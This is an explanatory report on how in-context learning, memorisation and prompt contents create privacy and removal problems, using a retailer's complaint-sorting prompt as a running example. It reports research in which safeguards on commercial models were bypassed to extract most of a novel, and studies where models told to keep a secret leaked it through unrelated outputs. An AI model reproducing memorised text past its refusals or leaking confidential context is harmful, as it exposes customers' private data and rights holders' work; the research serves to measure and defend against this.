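# Deploying language models that learn from their prompts: memorised data, private examples and removal after release

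## What in-context learning changes when a model is deployed

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. To write, it picks one token, adds it to the passage and computes again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that a developer sets by training. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer runs the model over a huge amount of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the tokens that came next slightly more probable. Developers now usually add later stages that train the model to follow instructions and reason through problems. The weights normally stay fixed after release, so typing a question into the model doesn't change them.

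That person supplies the context, which is everything the model reads before it answers. If the context contains a few worked examples of a task, the model will often continue the task, even if its developer never had that task in mind. This ability is called in-context learning, and the worked examples are called demonstrations.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested in-context learning at scale in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, using GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 175 billion weights. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction but no demonstrations. Their few-shot prompts typically contained 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as would fit in the 2,048-token context. With the same weights each time, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% few-shot on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

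Contexts have since grown much longer. In 2024 Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro up to 8,192 demonstrations, in a context of up to a million tokens. Prompting with a hundred or more demonstrations is called many-shot. With 997 sentence pairs in the prompt, the model's score for translating English into Bemba, a language of Zambia, was 15.3% higher than with one pair. On one set of news articles, however, the summaries got worse beyond 50 demonstrations, and the model occasionally made up dates and times.

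### A firm that sorts complaints

Consider a retailer that wants to send each customer complaint to the right department. It buys in a model from an outside developer and reaches it only by sending text and getting text back. It also has a store of 10,000 past complaints that its staff have already sorted by hand. The firm takes eight of them as demonstrations and puts the new complaint at the end. The prompt might look like this (the complaints are invented):

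```
Sort each complaint into one category: Billing, Delivery, Fault or Service.

Complaint: You took my money for a lamp that never arrived. Order 40417.
Category: Billing

Complaint: The courier left my parcel in the rain outside 12 Mill Lane.
Category: Delivery

Complaint: The kettle died after two days.
Category: Fault

Complaint: Your adviser hung up when I mentioned my hearing aid.
Category: Service

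Complaint: You still charge my late husband's account. Mrs D. Okafor.
Category: Billing

Complaint: Three weeks and no sofa.
Category: Delivery

Complaint: The heater gave my son an electric shock.
Category: Fault

Complaint: I have explained my illness to four people and nobody calls back.
Category: Service

Complaint: You charged me for a cable I never received.
Category:
```

The prompt follows the usual layout, which *In-Context Unlearning* (Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju, 2024) describes as an optional instruction, a series of inputs with their labels, and a query. The model continues the text after the last "Category:", and the preceding examples make one of the four category names very probable. The instruction doesn't settle whether a charge for a missing cable belongs under Billing or Delivery, but staff filed the lamp complaint under Billing, which makes that answer more likely.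 The prompt also carries an order number, a street address, a widow's name and two customers' health details to the developer's servers.

The firm does not have to use the same eight examples in every prompt. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared demonstrations that resembled the query with ones that did not. On BANKING77, a set of customer queries to a bank, the similar ones consistently did better, averaged over five models. They did not on mathematics problems and detective stories, where two questions can look alike but need different solutions. Sorting complaints is close to the banking task, so the firm has a reason to search its store for the eight complaints most similar to each new one. Any of the 10,000 stored complaints could then appear in a prompt.

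### In-context learning against fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, the older way to adapt a model, trains it further on examples of the task. It uses the firm's examples D once to compute new weights θ′ from the original weights θ. The model then answers from the new complaint q alone, with probability p(answer | q; θ′). In-context learning leaves θ unchanged and puts D in front of q each time, which gives p(answer | D, q; θ).

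| | Fine-tuning | In-context learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What changes | The weights | The text the model reads |
| Where the examples' influence sits | Spread through θ′ | In the context |
| How long it lasts | Until someone replaces or retrains the model | As long as the examples, or text derived from them, stay in the context |
| When the main cost falls | Once, in training | On every query |

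Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, liken fine-tuning to a closed-book exam and in-context learning to an open-book one. They gave 18 open models the same strings from invented grammars, either as training data or as context, and tested whether each model then assigned higher probability to new grammatical strings than to ungrammatical ones. Fine-tuning generally did better when the test strings came from the same grammar. When the test strings came from a different grammar, the two methods did equally well, and in-context performance varied much more from model to model.

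For facts, however, in-context learning can work better than fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on "B's mother is A" may fail when asked who A's son is. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested whether Gemini 1.5 Flash could work back from descriptions of fictional celebrities to their names. Its accuracy was near zero after ordinary fine-tuning and almost perfect with the whole dataset in context. This would make sense if fine-tuning is good for learning a pattern from many cases, while context lets a model use a particular statement flexibly. The retailer might well get better accuracy from fine-tuning, since it has 10,000 labelled complaints and new ones will look much like them. It uses demonstrations because they need no training run or access to the weights, and because staff can change them in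 a minute.

How a model with fixed weights learns from a prompt is still largely unknown. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) gives a partial explanation by showing that, for a block of the transformer (the standard design for language models), processing a query with context is mathematically equivalent to processing it without the context but with slightly altered weights. The altered weights only describe the context's effect. The stored weights don't change, and a new query without the demonstrations uses the original weights θ.

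Removing a demonstration still takes some care. To save work, a model stores intermediate results for the text it has processed in a key–value cache. Chlon and Huang (2026) point out in *When Thoughts Become Memory* that every cache entry after a passage carries information from that passage, so hiding the passage from the model leaves its information in the later entries. The operator has to delete the passage and recompute everything that followed.

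### What else a context holds

In 2026, demonstrations are often a small part of the context. A deployed prompt may also hold the operator's instructions, retrieved documents, tool output and earlier turns of the conversation. The retailer's model might look up an order in a database, check the returns policy and reread the customer's last three messages before it picks a category. Different people write these texts, and the firm controls only some of them.

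Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, explains that a model does not permanently learn from earlier turns, because a chat does not update its weights. The service stores the messages separately and feeds them, or summaries of them, back in as context. An assistant can therefore seem to remember a customer from last month when it is using stored text.

### Where the safety problems come from

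Removing information is difficult partly because it can sit in both the weights and the context, and deleting it from one leaves it in the other. Suppose Mrs Okafor asks the retailer to remove her complaint. Staff can take it out of the prompt, but if the firm had also fine-tuned a model on the stored complaints, that model's weights would still contain whatever it had learned from hers. A prompt can also reintroduce information that has been deleted from the weights. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) calls this ununlearning and illustrates it with a model that has lost the concept of a tiger but still has "cat", "big" and "striped", which it needs for other things. A prompt that defines a tiger in those terms restores the concept. This can happen even to a model that never saw a tiger in training.

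The context can also hold several copies of the same fact. In one of Ohrimenko's examples, a user tells an assistant "I live in Paris" and later wants to withdraw it. If only that message and the reply to it are deleted, later replies that drew on the message still reveal the location. Ohrimenko's strict rule is to delete the message, every reply whose context included it, every reply whose context included one of those replies, and so on. This removes a lot of text that doesn't reveal the location, but any less strict rule requires somebody to judge which replies do.

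In-context learning also limits what a developer can learn from testing a model before release, because the model's behaviour depends on its context as well as its weights. The developer can try only a sample of contexts, and other people will write the ones used after release. The retailer alone can choose and order eight complaints from 10,000 in about 10^32 ways. Most of those prompts probably sort complaints about equally well, but nobody can check more than a tiny fraction of them. Agarwal and colleagues also found that, with enough demonstrations, Gemini 1.5 Pro could override biases from its pre-training. The person complaining writes the last entry in the prompt, so every context the firm sends includes text from someone outside it. The developer's tests of the model are therefore only weak evidence about how the retailer's complaints sorter will behave.

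Deleting from the weights raises a problem of its own, because a record there has no address. In the retailer's store each complaint is a row, and staff can delete the row. Training produces nothing like a row. Each training step adjusts a vast number of weights at once, and each weight collects adjustments from a vast number of records. The words for what can go wrong here are worth fixing now:

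- **Memorisation** is the storage of particular training data in the weights, so that someone can recover traces or whole passages from the model.
- **Extraction** is getting the model to reproduce training text word for word, or nearly so. As Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, stress, text that the model copies out of its own prompt is no evidence of memorisation. If the sorter prints Mrs Okafor's name while her complaint is in the prompt, the prompt is the obvious source.
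- **Membership inference** is judging from a model's responses whether a given record was in its training data or its prompt. It can succeed without a single word of the record coming out.

Researchers disagree about how far memorised text is confined to particular parts of a model. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) continued the pre-training of Pythia, a family of open research models, with new passages added to the data. They found that the model reproduced memorised passages partly through its general language ability, and concluded that memorisation cannot be attributed to specific weights. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained models on children's stories, repeating 100 of them 128 times, then tried to remove the neurons responsible for the repeated text. This damaged the model's general predictions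 more when the repeated text was natural prose than when it was random strings. The result is relevant to customer complaints, which are also natural prose.

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, also found memorisation spread across Pythia models, but with distinct peaks, mostly in the lower layers. Setting a very small number of weights to zero stopped models of up to 2.8 billion weights from reciting the sampled passages and made predictions on other text only modestly worse. In models of up to a billion weights, intervening on a single attention head (a component that carries information between positions in the text) was enough to stop the recitation. These interventions seem to disable a mechanism shared by many recited passages rather than remove an individual record, and their wider side effects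 remain unclear.

A developer can plan for removal during training. Ghosal and colleagues assign each repeated text its own set of neurons, which can be removed afterwards. In models of up to 1.7 billion weights, removing those neurons more than halved the gap between how well the model predicted repeated and unseen texts. The retailer can't add this later because it bought a finished model.

### The decisions the firm faces

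Before launch the retailer has to settle the first three of these questions. The rest arrive with the first removal request.

1. How much of its training data has the bought-in model memorised, and could an ordinary prompt draw any of it out?
2. Which of the 10,000 complaints may go into a prompt, and do they go in as written or in some altered form?
3. How do the chosen demonstrations change the model's answers, and which tests must staff repeat when they swap one?
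4. When a customer, a copyright holder or a regulator asks for something to go, does the request reach the store, the prompts, the saved conversations, the weights or all of them?
5. If the weights have to change, who can change them, and what test would show that the data are gone?
6. If nobody can change the weights, is it enough to stop the model from giving out the content?
7. What keeps the removed material from coming back in a retrieved document, an old conversation or the next complaint?

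## Measuring what the model has memorised

The retailer can judge its bought-in model only by the text that comes back. Researchers with access to the weights often work the same way. Their usual method is the prefix–suffix test, which Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, describe as the most common one in both research and developers' release reports:

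1. Take 100 tokens of text from the model's training data.
2. Cut the passage in half. The first 50 tokens are the prefix and the last 50, about 38 words, are the suffix.
3. Give the model the prefix and nothing else. Let it write 50 tokens, taking the most probable token each time (greedy decoding).
4. Compare the output with the suffix. If all 50 tokens match, count the passage as extracted.
5. Repeat with thousands of passages and report the share extracted.

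A match of that length is strong evidence that the model has memorised the passage. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) quotes the researcher Nicholas Carlini's argument that if a model outputs a large and unique enough passage, it must have stored that passage somewhere. A failure to match is much weaker evidence that the model hasn't memorised the passage, partly because the test is so strict.

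### Why exact matching undercounts

Greedy decoding gives one ending per prefix. A deployed model usually picks among several probable tokens, so it writes different endings on different occasions, and a passage that fails the test may still come out regularly in use. For a prefix x and a suffix z₁ … z₅₀, the probability of the exact wording is

p = p(z₁ | x) × p(z₂ | x, z₁) × … × p(z₅₀ | x, z₁ … z₄₉)

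Anyone who can see the model's token probabilities can compute this without generating any text.

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. When Llama 1 13B, an open model from Meta, continues one prefix using greedy decoding, its output differs slightly from the book, so the standard test records a failure. But the book's exact wording has a probability of 14.3%, so the model would produce it about once in every seven attempts with sampling.

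Exact matching also misses near-copies, such as the greedy ending. The researchers therefore wanted the total probability of every ending within five edits of the original, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. They couldn't add these up one by one, because even with only two replacements allowed, a 50-token suffix has more than 10¹² variants. Sampling also takes a lot of computation, since a reliable estimate for a passage that comes out once in a thousand attempts needs about 100,000 samples.

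They instead used beam search, which extends many partial endings at once and keeps the 20 most probable at each step. Adding up the probabilities of the near-copies it finds gives a lower bound on the total. This works because a passage counts as extractable only if its probability is at least 0.001, which over 50 tokens means a typical probability of about 0.87 per token. Such an ending must rank near the top at almost every step, and those are the endings that beam search keeps. For the *Gatsby* passage the bound was 71.6%, five times the probability of the exact wording.

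The choice of measure makes a large difference to the result. These are the shares of 10,000 Wikipedia training passages that the researchers extracted from OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data:

| What counts as extraction | Share of passages |
| --- | --- |
| The greedy ending matches exactly | 0.61% |
| The exact ending has a probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% |
| The greedy ending is within five edits | 1.62% |
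| The endings within five edits have a combined probability of at least 0.1% | 2.57% |

All these rates stayed near zero on Wikipedia passages written after the model's training data ended, so the matches found with the looser measures weren't just lucky guesses.

The undercount also seems to grow with model size. In *The Great Gatsby*, counting near matches added 76 passages for Llama 2 7B and 1,606 for Llama 2 70B. For 1,289 of those 1,606, the model could not have produced the exact wording when choosing only among its 40 most probable tokens. The differences were often trivial, such as a space beside a dash.

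For customer data, the number of edits is a crude measure of harm. A missing comma and a wrong house number each count as one edit, but only the wrong house number protects the customer. The retailer should check names, addresses and order numbers separately.

### Separating memory from good guessing

A model can complete a sentence correctly without having memorised it if the ending is easy to predict. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, by Cooper and colleagues, shows how this can produce misleading results. One published method searches for a short prompt that makes the model produce a given sentence, and treats success as evidence of memorisation. The method finds such a prompt for a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. But it also finds one for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, which the model tested could not have memorised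 because its training data ended long before then.

Running the same test on matched text that the model can't have seen shows how often it reproduces a passage by guessing. One comparison used 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated 2021 to 2023, which were in OLMo 2's training data, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024, which were not. With 10-token suffixes, OLMo 2 32B reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, with a false-positive rate of 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction was no better than guessing. With 50-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single control that turned out to contain older text.

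Where token probabilities are available, the controls can also set a threshold for individual passages. Score each of N unseen passages by the probability of its suffix, score the suspect passage the same way, and compute

(1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the suspect) / (N + 1)

A small value means that the model reproduces almost no unseen passage as easily as the suspect one. The number of controls limits how strong the claim can be, because with 999 controls the smallest possible value is 0.1%, however easily the model reproduces the suspect passage. The controls also have to resemble the suspect passages in source, format and length.

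The same work distinguishes what a model has memorised from what someone could extract from it. For *The Da Vinci Code* and Llama 3.1 70B, the researchers used a later book by the same author to set the threshold for counting a passage as memorised. Passages covering 68.5% of the novel met it, but those with a 95% chance of coming out word for word within 100,000 attempts covered only 12.3%. A retailer worried about leaks cares mostly about the smaller figure, but the larger one also matters if someone asks to have their text removed from the weights.

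### Do demonstrations draw out memorised text?

Deployed prompts seldom consist of a bare prefix. The retailer's has eight demonstrations in it, and there is some evidence that demonstrations make memorised text easier to recover. Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, took 200 entries from the training portion of each of four public datasets:

- WNLI, sentence pairs that turn on what a pronoun refers to
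- RTE, pairs of texts where the task is to judge whether one follows from the other
- TREC, short questions sorted by the kind of answer they need
- DBpedia, Wikipedia titles and abstracts sorted by topic

The researchers cut each entry in two, gave GPT-4 the first part with the entry's label, and had it write the rest. They put 0, 25, 50, 100 or 200 demonstrations before this prompt, which were other entries from the same dataset with both parts filled in. Each larger set included the smaller ones. GPT-4 then graded its own completions as exact, near-exact or wrong, and human reviewers corrected 5% of the grades. The researchers counted exact and near-exact completions as memorised.

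| Demonstrations | Entries recovered, from the lowest dataset to the highest |
| --- | --- |
| None | 11–16.5% |
| 25 or 50 | 18–63.5% |
| 100 or 200 | 24–75% |

Most of the rise usually came with the first 25 demonstrations. TREC then levelled off at around 40% and DBpedia at around 53%, while WNLI climbed to 75% and RTE reached only 24%. Adding more demonstrations also turned some near-exact completions into exact ones.

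The researchers removed parts of the prompt to find out which was responsible. The text of the demonstrations mattered most. Removing the labels made little difference, except on WNLI, where recovery with 200 demonstrations fell by 22.5 percentage points. An instruction naming the dataset helped only when there were no demonstrations.

Accuracy on the datasets' own tasks tended to rise with recovery. The correlation was between 0.88 and 1.00 on three datasets, and −0.30 on RTE. The paper suggests that part of the benefit of in-context learning may come from memory. That is possible, but each correlation seems to be calculated from five points, one for each number of demonstrations. Demonstrations could raise both accuracy and recovery without either causing the other.

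This 2024 result covers only one model, which is now several generations old. The researchers also tried GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose output they found hard to control, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which declined to reproduce the entries. They chose the four datasets because a pilot test indicated that GPT-4 had been trained on them. The study therefore has no unseen entries for comparison, which makes it hard to tell how much of the rise is due to memorisation.

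Demonstrations might have raised recovery simply by showing GPT-4 what to do. With no demonstrations and no instruction, the prompt gave a label and part of a text, with little to indicate that GPT-4 should finish the text in the original words. An instruction to do so raised recovery at zero demonstrations, so some of the rise with demonstrations probably came from making the request clear.

Demonstrations also contain patterns that make unseen entries easier to guess. In one WNLI entry, "I put the heavy book on the table and it broke" is followed by "The heavy book broke." The second sentence repeats a clause from the first and replaces the pronoun with a noun. After seeing 25 such pairs, a capable model could probably complete many new ones. The label would help it choose the noun, so its score would fall without labels, as GPT-4's did. Golchin and colleagues traced that drop to cases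 where GPT-4 wrote another ending that the dataset gives for the same first sentence. But a model that was only following the pattern would make the same mistake. TREC has a similar weakness, since its questions average ten words and the missing part may be only two to four words. Endings that short produced many false positives on Wikipedia.

A proper control would use new entries, written in the same format after GPT-4's training data ended. Let Sₖ be the share of seen entries recovered with k demonstrations, and Uₖ the share of unseen ones. The part of the rise that depends on having seen the data is

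(Sₖ − S₀) − (Uₖ − U₀)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that demonstrations raised recovery of seen entries from 15% to 60% and recovery of unseen entries from 5% to 40%. The gains would be 45 and 35 points, and the 10-point difference would be attributed to memory. If recovery of unseen entries had stayed at 5%, all 45 points would be attributed to memory.

Later work suggests that this control is necessary. In *Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners* (2025), a prompt with five demonstrations made the answer options of some multiple-choice questions easy to recover, because other questions in the same subject had identical or similar options. The researchers dropped every question with an option that appeared twice before they counted anything as memorised.

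Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, compared datasets that models had seen in training with datasets they had not, using 13 open models. They placed another entry from the same dataset before each text and measured whether the model then gave the text a higher or lower probability. The probability usually rose on unseen datasets but often fell on training datasets, perhaps because the model had little left to learn from the example and the extra text disrupted its recall. The share of texts whose probability fell separated seen from unseen datasets with a score of 99.9%, where guessing scores 50%. Three older methods scored between 75.7% and 89.6%.

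An example from the training data made memorised text less probable here, but this may not contradict the GPT-4 result, because the two experiments measure different things. Zawalski and colleagues scored plain text, which a model can continue without being told to. GPT-4 was tuned to answer users and may need examples before it recites anything. If so, demonstrations mainly tell a chat model to recite and do little to strengthen its recall. Checking this guess would require both measurements on the same model.

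In the GPT-4 experiment, the demonstrations came from the same public dataset as the target. This is somewhat reassuring for the retailer, because eight private complaints are unlikely to match anything in the model's training data so closely, although eight public reviews might.

### Retrieved documents and ordinary prompts

Other text in the context can also change what a model reproduces. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) tested this on 50,000 passages of web text, using three open models of about 7 to 8 billion weights. They measured the probability of a 32-token suffix after the prefix alone, then again with a retrieved document placed before the prefix. They counted a passage as exposed if its suffix had a probability above roughly one in nine million.

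The retrieved document made little difference with long prefixes, but with 32-token prefixes it changed which passages were exposed, even where the total stayed the same. Falcon 7B had 44 exposed passages both without a document and with a related one, but the reported overlap implies that only 37 were the same. For Llama 3 8B, a retrieved discussion of words for a lover of silence raised the probability of some lines from Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" from about one in 1.7 billion to one in 6,700.

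The threshold was very low, and the researchers did not test matched unseen passages, so some of the exposed text may just be predictable. In one example of newly exposed text, the suffix mostly repeats sentences already in the prefix, which the model could have copied. Still, the Keats example is hard to explain that way. A test on bare prefixes can miss passages that the model would produce when given a fuller prompt.

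They also found that chat formatting sharply reduced measured memorisation. If the prefix is in a user's message, the model has to write the suffix as a reply, which isn't how the two appeared in training. This reduction was much larger than any effect of the retrieved documents. A firm that tests through a chat interface will therefore tend to find less memorised data than the weights contain.

Few users would deliberately give a model the start of a training document, known as a prefix. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared prefixes with more ordinary prompts on three open models, and searched the full training data for every output. Everyday sentences, and sentences close to the subject matter of the training data, drew out much less of that data than prefixes did. With the ordinary prompts, the longest stretch that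 an output shared with the training data averaged 13 to 18 tokens, compared with 25 to 32 for prefixes. At most 0.03% of outputs were complete matches of 50 tokens or more, compared with 0.14% to 0.52% for prefixes.

In three of four comparisons, models given no prompt or one common word reproduced about as much training text as under the prefix test, and sometimes more. Most of this text was duplicated licences, code and templates. Barmina and colleagues point out that the averages can't rule out memorisation of any particular document.

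These results are fairly reassuring for the complaints sorter. Complaints are natural sentences, and the firm needs the model to return only one of four words. If the firm's software discards any output that isn't a category name, the sorter has almost no way to pass on a memorised passage. The risk would be greater if the firm used the same model to draft replies.

### Whole books from commercial models

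Most of these experiments used open models. Commercial services add training and filters meant to prevent recitation, and they often hide token probabilities. Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. They supplied the opening of a book and asked for the exact continuation. If that worked, they kept asking for more.

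They scored the output by near-verbatim recall:

near-verbatim recall = words of the book in long matching blocks / words in the whole book

The scoring program finds runs of identical words in the same order, joins runs separated by small gaps, and discards any block with fewer than 100 matching words, so a paraphrase of the plot scores zero.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the opening request. Gemini then produced 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* at a cost of $2.44, and Grok produced 70.3% at a cost of $8.16. The researchers bypassed the safeguards on the other two models and recovered 95.8% of the novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. As a control, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and could not get past the opening.

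These are close to worst cases. The researchers mostly chose books that an open model had already memorised heavily, tuned the settings for each service, and generally reported the best run. Even Gemini's filter interrupted some early attempts before they adjusted their set-up. In most experiments they recovered 10% of a book or less, though even 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, from Grok 3, was about 3,700 words. Because the settings differed, the figures can't be used to rank the four services. All four models are also now old.

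The results still show that a commercial product can contain most of a book and output it on request. They also show that a refusal is weak evidence that the text is missing from the model's weights. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but the researchers sometimes obtained other parts of a book by starting from later chapters.

### A test plan for the complaints sorter

The retailer doesn't know what its model trained on, so it has to test the model on text that the developer could plausibly have collected. Mrs Okafor's complaint is in a private data store, but she may also have posted it on a review site. The model could have learned something from a single copy. In *Hubble* (2025), researchers planted test questions in the training data of their own models. Accuracy on three question sets rose after one copy, and more copies made the memorisation stronger.

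| Text to probe | Purpose |
| --- | --- |
| Public reviews of the retailer from before the model's training data ended | Text the model may have seen |
| Public reviews from after that date | Matched text it can't have seen |
| A standard software licence and the opening of *Frankenstein* | Text it has almost certainly seen, to check that the test can detect anything |
| Invented complaints with invented names | A check on how often it guesses plausible details |

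The later reviews need checking for quotations from earlier ones. Private complaints are best left out at first, because every probe sends half of a complaint to the developer. Very short texts are also unsuitable. "Three weeks and no sofa", for example, is too short to have a 50-token suffix, and a correct guess at its last two words would not show that the model had memorised it.

The firm needs a fairly large sample. If the true extraction rate were 0.74%, as for OLMo 2 on Wikipedia, a test of 100 passages would have almost an even chance of finding none. A thousand passages would yield about seven. So the retailer might take 1,000 earlier reviews and 1,000 later ones, and run each under three conditions:

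- **No demonstrations.** An instruction to continue the text exactly, then the 50-token prefix.
- **Eight demonstrations.** The same instruction and prefix, after eight other reviews split into prefix and suffix. None of them should contain any of the target review.
- **The live prompt.** The sorter's real instruction and demonstrations, with invented details in place of customers' own, and the prefix where the new complaint would go.

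The live prompt asks for a category, so any long continuation in response to it is itself a fault. Comparing the other two conditions for earlier and later reviews provides the calculation missing from the GPT-4 study. If eight demonstrations raise recovery equally for both groups of reviews, they are probably helping the model to guess.

Staff should run each prefix once at the most predictable setting and then perhaps 20 times at the setting the firm will use. Twenty attempts have a 95% chance of catching a passage that the model produces one time in seven, but only a 2% chance of catching one that it produces one time in a thousand. Staff can score each output for an exact match and for a match within five token edits, using the closest of the 20 attempts in both the earlier and the later reviews. They should also flag any name, address or order number in the output that was not in the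 prompt, and check whether it belongs to a real person, because some will be invented.

If the firm finds no matches among the reviews, it should first check whether the model continued the licence and *Frankenstein*. If the model didn't continue those either, the test shows only that it tends not to recite text, and gives no evidence about whether it memorised the reviews. If it did continue them, zero matches in 1,000 reviews is good evidence that the model would reproduce fewer than about 0.3% of similar reviews, given the same prompts and number of attempts.

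A negative result would not show that the reviews are absent from the weights. *Elephants Never Forget* (2024), a study of how models memorise public data tables, cautions that when its own tests find nothing, the model may have seen a table without memorising it, or the tests may have been too weak. A longer prefix, a different retrieved document or a few thousand more attempts might still recover a review that this test missed. The result also applies only to the model version the firm tested, so staff will have to repeat the test when the developer replaces that version.

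## Deciding which private records may go into the prompt

Those tests do not cover the eight complaints that the retailer puts into the prompt. Customers never see the prompt, but every answer depends on it, so someone who collects enough answers can sometimes work out which records it contains.

### How answers reveal the examples

A model tends to be more confident about the label of a record when the labelled record is in its prompt. If the prompt contains Mrs Okafor's complaint with the label "Billing", and somebody submits the same complaint, the model might give "Billing" a probability of 0.99, compared with 0.8 for a similar complaint that isn't in the prompt. Anyone with a copy of a complaint can therefore submit it and treat unusually high confidence as a sign that it is in the prompt. This is membership inference, applied to the prompt instead of the training data.

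Two rates describe how well a test detects which records are in the prompt. The true positive rate is the share of records in the prompt that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other records it wrongly flags. A looser threshold raises both, so researchers usually fix the false positive rate at a low level and report the true positive rate at that level. Random guessing gives equal rates.

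Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024), in *On the Privacy Risk of In-context Learning*, ran this test on GPT-2 XL, a model of 1.5 billion weights. For each of four datasets they tried 1,000 prompts with four demonstrations each, and kept the 50 most accurate that had no records in common. They compared these with fine-tuned models of similar accuracy. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the test found these shares of the records:

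| Dataset | In the prompt (± standard deviation) | In the fine-tuning data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AG News (news topics) | 22.2% ± 21.2 | 0.1% |
| CB (whether one text supports another) | 27.2% ± 20.4 | 5.1% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 13.7% ± 18.7 | 0.2% |
| TREC (types of question) | 1.9% ± 6.7 | 0.3% |

The spread is wide partly because each prompt has only four records to find, so its score moves in steps of 25 percentage points. The gap on TREC is much weaker than the others. At a false positive rate of 10% it reverses, with 22.1% for prompts and 25.8% for fine-tuning.

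The privacy risk that the AG News figures imply for the retailer depends on what the observer already knows. Someone who tested all 10,000 stored complaints would flag about two of the eight in the prompt, along with about ten that aren't in it. But someone who tested one particular complaint, and thought it as likely as not to be in the prompt, would be over 99% sure after a positive result, because the test flags 22.2% of complaints that are in the prompt and only 0.1% of those that aren't.

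That test needs the model's probabilities, which many services hide, but *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks that infer membership from generated text alone. It reports their advantage over guessing, on a scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 100% (always right). The advantage exceeded 95% for LLaMA on AG News and DBpedia, and 60% for GPT-3.5 on TREC. The LLaMA result came from an attack designed for services that return only a label from a fixed list, as the complaints sorter does. The attacker needed the record, its correct label and a prompt whose demonstrations stayed the same between queries.

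These attacks confirm that a known record is in the prompt but don't reveal the contents of an unknown one. For most of the retailer's customers, that shows little except that they complained. It would matter far more to a clinic whose prompt holds notes on patients with one disease, because a patient's presence in the prompt would reveal the diagnosis. The retailer's sorter also sends its answers to staff, so an outsider might learn only which department replied.

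Searching the store for similar complaints exposes more of them. If the firm picks eight complaints at random, any given one has a 0.08% chance of being in the prompt. With a search, anyone who submits a copy of a stored complaint will probably pull it into the prompt, so all 10,000 can be tested for membership. Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering*, showed that the copy need not be exact. They had another model reword the texts, then used the reworded copies to probe a question-answering service that retrieved one demonstration per query. On news articles, a text-only attack found 26.5% of members with Gemma 1.1 2B and 36.3% with Pythia 1.4B, at a false positive rate of 1%. Both models are small, and this attack did worse on a model with 7 billion weights.

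### Evidence from newer models

Newer evidence suggests that larger models leak more. Duan and colleagues had earlier found that the smallest GPT-2 leaked more than GPT-2 XL at similar accuracy. They suggested that larger models generalise better, so seeing a particular record changes their answers less.

In spring 2026, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues tested eight commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 (*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*). They put a secret number in the context, told the model never to reveal it, and gave it ordinary, unrelated tasks. The models refused every direct request for the number, but the researchers trained decoders on each model's output and recovered all the two-digit secrets from Opus and Gemini, and 82% of the four-digit secrets from Opus. These figures are for the best of many prompts and decoders. More capable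 models generally leaked more, and the decoders never did better than chance on four-digit secrets from GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast.

According to the researchers, a model avoids a value it has to protect, and this avoidance leaves a pattern in its output. With a one-line confidentiality instruction, their decoder got 5.4% of Opus's digits right, below the 10% expected from guessing. With a long, detailed policy, the decoder got 64.3% right.

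Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, found that instructions had the opposite effect on Qwen3-8B, an open model. They put a four-digit PIN in the prompt and asked for random numbers. An observer with the weights and the prompt template could usually tell from a single list which of four PINs the prompt contained, or that it contained none. Accuracy was 79.2% with a simple instruction not to reveal the PIN and 44.0% with a warning about leakage audits. Guessing would give 20%. The two studies used different models and wording, so both findings may be right. Either way, an operator can't assume that a sterner instruction will keep a record private.

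Customer complaints are more like stored user memories, such as health conditions and money troubles, than like a PIN that the model has been told to protect. Fairoze and colleagues tested whether such memories could be detected from Opus's routine replies. A trained classifier detected 63.8% of the attributes that were present, and its true positive rate exceeded its false positive rate by 31.9 percentage points. The difference was 5.8 points for a second model that looked only for stated or implied disclosures. At a false positive rate of 2.4%, the classifier detected 14.0% of the attributes and the second model 8.2%. The replies therefore reveal something about the memories, but the signal is fairly weak.

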